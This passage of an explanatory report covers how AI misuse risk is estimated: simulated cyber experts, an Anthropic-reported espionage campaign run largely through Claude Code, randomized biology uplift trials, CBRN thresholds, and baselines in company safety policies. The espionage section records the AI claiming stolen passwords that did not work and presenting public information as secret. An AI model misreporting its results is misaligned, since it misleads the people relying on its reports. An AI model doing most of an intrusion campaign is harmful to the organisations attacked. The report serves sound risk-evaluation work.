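For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five cybersecurity professionals and asking it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team also compared the simulated experts with the humans on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans' estimates of the overall increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. The simulated experts were therefore least reliable on the quantities that speed is most likely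 to change.

With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because AI could write personalised emails and research their recipients. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them.

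Part of that fall may be an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. If a baseline range includes a small chance of an enormous loss and the new range leaves it out, the average falls even if attackers are no less capable.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for a change in risk in any scenario. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would increase an attacker's risk of arrest or require infrastructure he lacked. If that is right, doubling an attacker's speed rarely doubles his attempts, and the simple calculation's figure of 20 units is too high. But the evidence for this is mostly the opinion of simulated experts, whose estimates of quantities were lower than people's in the only case where a comparison was possible.

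### Spies with an AI system

A month earlier, a real case had cast some doubt on the idea that AI hinders skilled spies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in mid-September 2025, in which hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

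Anthropic estimated that the AI system did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, the AI system worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. An operator who spends 10 minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

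The methods were mostly old. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and the software it built itself mainly connected those programs to the AI system. The AI's help is therefore close to pure acceleration, at least for a state that already employs hackers. Anthropic thought that less experienced groups might now be able to run such campaigns too, and for them the same help would be enablement.

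The AI system also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check its results, so the campaign progressed more slowly than the system's speed suggested. The simulated experts had predicted this kind of delay, but it did not stop the group from breaking in.

Other security experts doubted parts of the account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some thought the company had played down the human role, and that some researchers suspected a marketing motive. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. A day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its statement that the AI system had made thousands of requests per second to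 say that it had made thousands in total at its peak, often several per second.

The critics quoted by TechRadar also said security professionals already knew that AI tools speed up attacks. That may be true, but a familiar attack on 30 organisations does more damage than the same attack on 10. The more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have attacked without Claude. If it would have had the staff to attack all 30 anyway, Claude reduced a government's wage costs without increasing the number of targets. The case is good evidence that attackers can run known methods with much less human work, but it doesn't show how much harm that added.

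### Subtracting defence

Anthropic defended its decision to keep releasing such models by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited are also crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign's data. A fair estimate of the harm AI adds therefore has to subtract the harm it prevents.

In the example that started with 10 units of harm, faster attackers made 200 attempts instead of 100. If defenders use AI to halve the success rate from 2 to 1 percent, expected harm returns to 10. More generally, to find whether AI increases expected harm, divide the new value by the old one for attempts, success rate and harm per success, then multiply the three ratios. Harm increases if the result is more than 1. If the success rate halves and harm per success stays the same, harm rises by 50 percent when attempts triple but falls by 40 percent when attempts rise by a fifth.

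AI that speeds up attackers' and defenders' technical work equally can still increase harm if defenders also have steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose someone announces a flaw in a widely used program. Attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit it. Defenders need 20 days to write a fix and another 20 to test it and install it everywhere, so their systems are exposed for 10 days. If AI halves all of these times, the exposure falls to 5 days. But if testing and installation still take 20 days, because hospitals and factories have to schedule the installation, the attackers are ready after 15 days and the defenders after 30, so the exposure grows to 15 days.

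Defenders do much better if they find the flaw first. A software company that uses AI to check its program before selling it can remove a flaw before any attacker can use it, and one fix protects every customer. The AI system is therefore likely to reduce harm overall where defenders get it early and updates install automatically. It is likely to increase harm where people depend on old equipment that nobody maintains, or where an attack works by getting a person to trust a plausible letter, although a bank or an email provider may be able to block such fraud for everyone at once.

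Neither quantitative model settles the balance between attack and defence, because both rely on judgements about defence rather than measurements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves out new defences, partly because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also sets defence at zero in its main estimate, but it describes defensive AI as most mature against phishing and other mass crimes, which account for most of its total.

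The second paper does test how much defensive AI might reduce its $67.9 billion estimate of added harm. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from mass crimes, and to $30.7 billion if it prevented three quarters. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attacks.

This test is too strict on defenders, because it assumes they can prevent only the harm that AI adds. Better filters and faster fixes would also stop attacks that don't involve AI. If existing harm is $500 billion and AI adds $67.9 billion, defences that cut the total by 12 percent would bring it back to $500 billion. The cut would actually have to be somewhat larger, since the $500 billion includes security spending, which organisations don't get back when an attack is blocked. Still, a modest improvement in defence across all cybercrime could outweigh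 a large increase in AI-assisted attacks. These models don't show whether defenders will achieve that improvement.

### Why rare disasters defeat the arithmetic

Subtracting the harm that defence prevents makes sense for phishing because attacks and defences both consist of many similar events. If an estimate is wrong, the error will show up in next year's losses. Estimates for a harm that has never happened and might kill millions can't be checked this way.

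Whether to welcome an AI system can depend on how likely a disaster was without it. Suppose a system helps doctors save 20 more lives a year but doubles the annual chance that someone causes a disaster killing 10 million people. If that chance was one in a million, doubling it adds 10 expected deaths a year, so the system saves 10 lives a year on balance. If it was one in 10,000, doubling it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, a net loss of 980 lives.

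Fifty years without such a disaster wouldn't show whether the annual risk is one in a million or one in 10,000, because the chance of such a run is 99.995 percent at the lower rate and 99.5 percent at the higher one. Experts can estimate the risk, but there is no record of outcomes to correct their estimates.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* runs into this problem when it moves from cybercrime to biological attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, the success rate has never been observed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. The paper therefore doesn't estimate expected casualties. It argues that physical work and practical skill currently limit what an attacker can do, so faster access to information may not raise the chance of success much. But it warns that automation may be weakening those limits.

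That reassurance is weaker for very large harms. Under the product rule, if AI help doubles the chance of success at one early stage, it also doubles the chance of completing the whole series, however unlikely the later stages are. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would be negligible for a burglary, but for an event that would kill 10 million people it adds the 10 expected deaths a year in the example.

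Averages can also leave out the worst cases. The most damaging single attack in the cybercrime model costs $10 billion, so the total excludes any larger disaster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected damage and that experts find these hard to include when they estimate an average. It suggests modelling extreme losses separately, and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. A government could then decide, for example, that no AI system should add more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of 10,000 deaths, regardless of its ordinary benefits. It would still need a credible estimate of that chance, which nobody yet has for biological attacks.

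## What experiments on uplift have found

Most inputs to a calculation of expected harm are guesses, but researchers can directly measure how much an AI system changes a person's chance of completing a task. They do this in randomized trials, randomly assigning people to work with or without the system. The best of these trials concern biology, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

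### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant helps beginners repair broken radios. They recruit 200 people and randomly assign 100 to each of two groups. Both groups get tools and an internet connection, but only one gets the assistant. If 30 people with the assistant and 20 without it have repaired their radios after a week, the uplift ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has many more handy people than the other, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the assistant.

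Each choice in this design can change the result, even with the same assistant. If the participants have never held a screwdriver, nearly everyone may fail with or without help, and the ratio will be mostly luck. If they are electricians, nearly everyone may succeed, and the ratio will be close to 1. Giving both groups a repair manual removes much of what the assistant could have added. A one-hour deadline may make the assistant look essential, while a one-month deadline gives the other group time to catch up. The judges should not know which room each radio came from, or their expectations may affect the scores.

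Researchers also choose whether to leave the AI system's safety filters on, which shows what an ordinary user would get, or turn them off, which shows what someone might get by evading them. They can also train participants to use the system. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run such trials. One expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI but thought they might do well after six months of practice.

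### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of laboratory work took place near Boston between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The team, from Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI adds to biology, designed five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

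Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher and no written instructions beyond the goal of each task. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know whose they were.

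Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference or that it slightly lowered the completion rate. If two more people with AI had finished, their rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than that of the group without it.

The team had expected more successes, and chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8 percent would finish with the internet and 40.4 percent with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records predicted the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Everyone had underestimated how hard the work was for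 beginners, and most had overestimated how much AI would help.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range.

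To see how wide the interval is, suppose 20 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone. With AI, the central estimate is 28, but the interval runs from 15, which would mean that AI made them worse, to 52. Because that range includes both 20, or no effect, and 40, or twice as many, the trial cannot show that AI helped and cannot rule out an important difference. Under the model, the probability of some positive effect was about 85 percent.

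The result is evidence against very large effects. A fivefold increase, the smallest that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a safety trial should be able to detect, lies far outside the interval. This evidence applies only to people like the participants, using models from mid-2025. Even a doubling would be serious if the harm were catastrophic.

The partial results favoured AI more clearly. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, people with AI were more likely to have got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference was statistically significant when the team counted only people who had attended nearly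 every session, but the groups being compared were then not quite the ones that had been randomly assigned.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The team registered the trial's main measure of success before participants began work.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

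Many people attributed the small effect to tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and is hard to convey in written instructions. A novice can read how to handle living cells and still contaminate them. The participants gave this explanation some support, since both groups named YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

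But the AI models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

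In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks), published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of the participants' conversations with the AI models. The study closely examined one step in the DNA task, choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which requires no laboratory skill because a person can do it entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the laboratory work.

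According to the notebooks, many participants had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose an unsuitable method for joining them, which left 29 people whose attempt could have worked. The 12 successes are 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, which makes the bench work look considerably easier.

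If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right design may also have been better in the laboratory, and some of the wrong choices may have been the participants' own rather than the result of advice. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will stop novices however good the advice becomes.

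Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one by November 2026. The best laboratory evidence therefore describes models more than a year old. Better advice from newer models is a reason to expect more success in the laboratory, but it does not show that success has increased.

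### Biology on a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a desk. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, at SecureBio and at two universities. They used eight sets of problems. Some were multiple-choice questions about why an experiment had failed, and others were long exercises that required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest exercises.

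The study had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between using several AI models and using the internet alone. Testing the same people in both conditions removes the effect of differences in ability, which helps in such a small group. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked in only one condition.

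AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they rose about fourfold, from 5/95 (0.053) to 17/83 (0.205), while accuracy rose about three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure, and the interval excludes 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

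On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and outscoring them on a test does not show that a novice with AI could replace an expert in a laboratory.

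In one exercise, AI did not help. People with it scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the exercise was based, and they suspect that this removed the need for much of the AI's help.

The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Some novices ignored good answers or could not tell which of several models to believe. Measured uplift therefore depends partly on the user's judgement, and it could grow as people learn to use AI well, even without better models.

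### How both results can be right

The two studies measured different things. One had participants choose or write answers at a desk, which AI models do well. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory for weeks, where they had to work out what to do, do it by hand, notice mistakes and try again. A model can greatly improve how well people work out what to do without changing how many of them finish.

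An invented example shows how easily an experiment on a whole job could miss a real effect. Suppose the job has a planning stage and a practical stage. AI raises success in planning from 5 to 17 percent, roughly as in the desk study, and one in five of those who plan correctly completes the practical stage, with or without AI. The whole job then succeeds 1 percent of the time without AI and 3.4 percent with it. With 77 people in each group, the researchers should expect about one success without AI and two or three with it. They could easily see two in each group and report no difference, even though AI had more than tripled the chance of success.

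Participants in a laboratory experiment can also correct their mistakes, unlike people answering test questions. If their cells die, they can search for the cause and start again the next day. Over eight weeks, the group without AI can find many of the answers that the group with AI got in an hour, so a large initial difference in knowledge may end up as a modest difference in speed.

The desk study recorded answers at intervals. Scores with AI rose on most tests as people kept working, while scores without it hardly moved. This suggests that, at least over several hours, AI did more than save search time, and people without it would not have closed the gap just by working longer.

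The desk study is good evidence that AI gives novices much better answers to hard biological questions, but it is still not a good predictor of laboratory success. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether novices can act on those answers, though its results are too uncertain to confirm or rule out a worrying effect.

### Measuring time as well as success

A trial that measures only how many people finish a task can miss that AI helped them finish sooner. Suppose 30 percent of each group finishes, by week four with AI and by week eight without it. The trial would find a large difference if it ended at week four, but none if it counted only who had finished by week eight.

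Comparing average finishing times can mislead because the averages leave out people who never finish. If AI helps a few slow learners finish in the last week when they would otherwise have failed, their late times raise the average, and the group with AI can look slower because more of its members succeeded.

Hong and colleagues avoided this by including everyone in the average and counting people who did not finish as having taken the whole trial. If one person finishes on day 20 and another has not finished when the trial ends on day 56, their average is 38 days. By this measure, people with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Part of that difference arose because more people with AI completed the task, and those who did may also have finished earlier. The team found no clear difference in time for the other tasks. Participants could work on several tasks at once,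 so the figure is a better measure of progress through the programme than of speed on any one task.

Researchers also have to time tasks with a clock, because people judge their own speed badly. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, showed this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. Paskov and colleagues cite the trial as a reminder that the name "uplift study" implies a result that some of these studies do not find.

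That slowdown may no longer exist. In February 2026 METR reported that a follow-up with newer tools suggested a speedup, but it considered the estimate unreliable. Many programmers had refused to take part, or had withheld particular tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out would understate the speedup. The same problem could affect trials in other fields as people come to depend on AI tools.

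People can also feel worse while performing better. In the desk study of Zhang and colleagues, people using AI wrote far more accurate answers than people without it, but their answers showed more frustration. In the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A survey asking hackers or chemists whether AI speeds up their work would be weak evidence about whether it does.

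Time is the most important outcome to measure when participants could already do the task. If a trial measured only whether skilled hackers could break into a practice network, it might find that nearly all of them succeed with or without AI. It would be more useful to measure how many networks each hacker could enter in a week. Time also matters when an attacker has to finish before someone fixes a flaw or discovers the plan. When novices attempt a task that almost none of them complete, success matters more than time, because it means little that AI helped them fail sooner. Even then, recording both takes little effort, and without a record of time nobody can tell afterwards whether the group without AI was incapable or merely slower.

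### Deciding when an increase is large enough

Before a trial, somebody has to decide how large a difference between the two groups counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out one of the most explicit tests. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried the test on a frontier model before its release.

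The researchers first decide which stages of an attack the study covers and who counts as a non-expert. They set a maximum level of education for participants in each field, and a minimum in every field except the nuclear one. Participants then write plans, and specialists score the plans without knowing who had AI. Some participants plan with AI from the start, and the researchers compare them with people who have only the internet. Others plan without AI on the first day and revise their plans with it on the second, so the researchers can distinguish help in creating a plan from help in improving one.

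To count as "material uplift," a difference must be statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of comparisons. It must also equal at least 10 percent of the scale the specialists used to score the plans (10 points on a scale from 0 to 100). At least one measure must meet both conditions in both the comparison of new plans and the comparison of revised plans. For an overall finding of uplift, the model must also give expert-level instruction often enough, and the plans must reach a likelihood of success that the researchers derived from historical attempts.

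The study collected work from 527 participants. In all four fields, specialists rated some of the AI-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. But only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift, which compared them with the internet group's plans. An evaluator who looked only at the model's output would have found cause for concern in every field. After the company added safeguards, the researchers retested the model and it no longer crossed the thresholds.

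The 10-point rule suits common events better than rare ones. If AI doubled a plan's chance of success from 4 to 8 percent, the increase would be too small to count as material, however certain the researchers were of it. But a threshold should detect a doubling when an attack could kill thousands of people. In biology, the lowest of the specialists' average estimates that an AI-assisted plan would lead to the release of a weapon was 7 percent, so the increase on that measure would have been less than 10 points even if the chance without AI had been zero. Other measures could still have met the rule, but a threshold based on ratios as well as points would be safer for unlikely disasters.

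The study also had no group that revised its plans on a second day without AI, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra day of work. A finding of material uplift requires new plans to improve too, so the extra day could not produce a false finding by itself, but it does make the figures for revision less reliable.

None of the scores measures time, although Gupta and colleagues mention saved time when they explain why frontier models are a concern. The scores rate only how good a plan is or how likely it is to work. If AI let someone write an equally good plan in one hour instead of eight, the test would show no uplift.

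Vaccaro and colleagues would set the statistical standard differently, because missing a real danger in a safety trial can do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas most research treats a false positive as the worse error. They want a trial to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and they warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result has to meet a standard of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent.

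Meeting the 95 percent requirement takes more participants when success is rare. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, a standard calculation puts the number needed in each group at about 50 to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 to detect a doubling. That trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Its researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence.

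A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an equivalence test, in which researchers name the largest effect they would accept and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Both of the laboratory trial's main estimates have an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial would support the claim that AI multiplied success by less than five, but not the claim that AI less than doubled it. A regulator told only that there was "no significant difference" could not tell which of these claims the trial supports.

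They also recommend a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This condition was useful in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where novices improved, but readers could tell only from the models' own scores that the novices were wasting much of the help available to them.

### From volunteers to attackers

Researchers recruit students or professionals for uplift trials, because real attackers do not volunteer. These participants work for pay and stop after four hours. An attacker may be more determined and willing to spend years, but may also have less money, no laboratory and good reason to fear the police. The Active Site participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to acquire materials secretly. Some of these differences raise the estimate of uplift and others lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

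Trials also use safe tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether a person's performance on a substitute task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. This is sensible, but any conclusion about the dangerous task remains an inference, because nobody may test it directly. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift along one route does not rule it out along the others. The Active Site trial, as METR (2026) points out, addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI for laboratory work that he could not otherwise do. Its results are not direct evidence about a trained biologist who works twice as fast with AI. Such experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when they attempt something new.

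Differences in safeguards make the trials hard to compare. Participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, while those in the desk study used models with safeguards. Nearly 90 percent of the desk study's participants gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of 2025 did little to hinder these users, though some may have met a refusal without mentioning it, and many of the questions may not have triggered one.

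AI models can change while a trial is running. In the last weeks of the laboratory trial, the AI group gained access to two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair, but the result applies to a changing set of tools rather than to any one model. A model can also change without getting a new name. A researcher studying hacking told Paskov and colleagues that one model had begun to refuse more requests, and that his team could no longer get the earlier version. If half the participants in a trial worked before such a change and half after it, they would not all have received the same help.

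People in the comparison group, who are supposed to work without AI, may also use it by accident or on purpose when it is built into search engines and office software. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' computers and phones, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. A study that lets people work at home for months could not enforce such a ban nearly as well.

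The AI models tested in a trial are usually out of date by the time it ends. The laboratory results appeared six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released better models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to work out how uplift relates to models' scores on standard tests, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Researchers would run another trial with people only as an occasional check, or when the estimate passed a limit set in advance.

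The laboratory trial shows how far off a forecast based on test scores might be at present. The models already did well on biology tests, and the forecasters expected them to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase. One large laboratory trial provides almost no data for fitting a formula. Several more, with different models and different kinds of people, would be needed before test scores could replace trials. Until then, a company that wants to know what a new model adds has to run a slow trial or guess, and it often has to decide on a release before a trial could finish.

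## What to compare an AI system with

The laboratory trial near Boston compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. If the second group had used the previous year's AI models instead, the trial would have measured only what the newest models add to older ones. Any company that tests a model before release has to choose a comparison, and that choice can determine whether the result is alarming or negligible.

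### Five baselines

Suppose 24 in 100 volunteers succeed at a difficult but harmless laboratory exercise with the help of a new AI model. The table gives invented success rates for people who use something else.

| What people use instead | Successes per 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 24 |
| Internet search | 6 | 4 |
| The tools of a fixed past year, such as 2023 | 8 | 3 |
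| One competitor's model | 16 | 1.5 |
| The most helpful AI model already available | 20 | 1.2 |

The company could truthfully report that its model makes people 24 times as likely to succeed, or only a fifth more likely. The first figure exaggerates what the model adds, since almost everyone has a search engine. The smaller figure is the most useful for deciding whether withholding the model would stop anybody, but it doesn't show how much AI as a whole has changed.

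*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the "most risk-enabling models already available". These may not be the most capable models, because a weaker model that answers dangerous questions can help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses. The term "pre-AI" is loose, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a 2023 baseline therefore already includes chatbots.

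The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses several. It compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its biological thresholds.

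A post-AI baseline can also include or exclude a company's own earlier models, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. If it includes them, a company can make its next model look safer by releasing a slightly weaker one first. The same paper recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

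### How small steps add up

The conference paper warns that with post-AI baselines, each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Imagine that some harm starts at 100 units a year and six companies release models one after another. Each model adds 10 percent to the risk that the last one left, and every company has promised to hold back any model that adds more than 15 percent. The risk rises like this:

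100 → 110 → 121 → 133 → 146 → 161 → 177

All six models pass, yet the total risk is 77 percent above the starting point. If the companies had measured from the original 100 units, the second model would have failed, with a 21 percent increase. The limit would have allowed six increases of 15 percent, raising the risk by 131 percent. The proposed tenfold rule for police tracking had the same weakness.

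Real risk would not rise so evenly, and better defences might reduce it between releases. But each step would be very hard to detect. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed at baseline, as in the laboratory trial, a trial would need about 38,000 people per group to detect a 10 percent increase, by the same calculation that gave about 530 for a doubling. Six trials of ordinary size could each find no significant difference. A trial comparing the sixth model with the original baseline would need about 830 people per group to detect the whole 77 percent increase.

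The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, which decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and test systems against a stable baseline.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some companies use a post-AI baseline to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

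OpenAI's framework has the most detailed clause of this kind. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model that reaches one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this, and may then adjust the safeguards it requires only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

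These conditions are stricter than a rule that simply lets OpenAI copy a careless rival. However, OpenAI assesses for itself whether it has met them, and the framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. Under the separate rule on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal safety group should also consider rivals' models, and that rule doesn't repeat the four conditions. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without a formal adjustment.

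The clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. By then OpenAI had started rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may change.

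Anthropic's position has changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that it would then add little extra risk. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

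Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer contains that clause. Appendix A makes three commitments that depend on competitors, and none of them allows Anthropic to lower a safeguard:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly leads its rivals, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
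- If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. That alone does not establish that either commitment now applies.

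Neither commitment to delay applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. In that situation, the old clause let Anthropic lower a safeguard it had promised, and the new policy avoids the problem by promising less. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. It also plans to maintain its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

The policy still lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to a risk that rivals already pose. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish an analysis that compares its models and safeguards with competitors', explains how the comparison affected the decision, sets out the benefits of continuing and describes what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the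 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Other companies' clauses are vaguer. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under that test, two companies could release models that can help with the same attack, and each could say that the other's model would have been enough.

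### Whether the exception is justified

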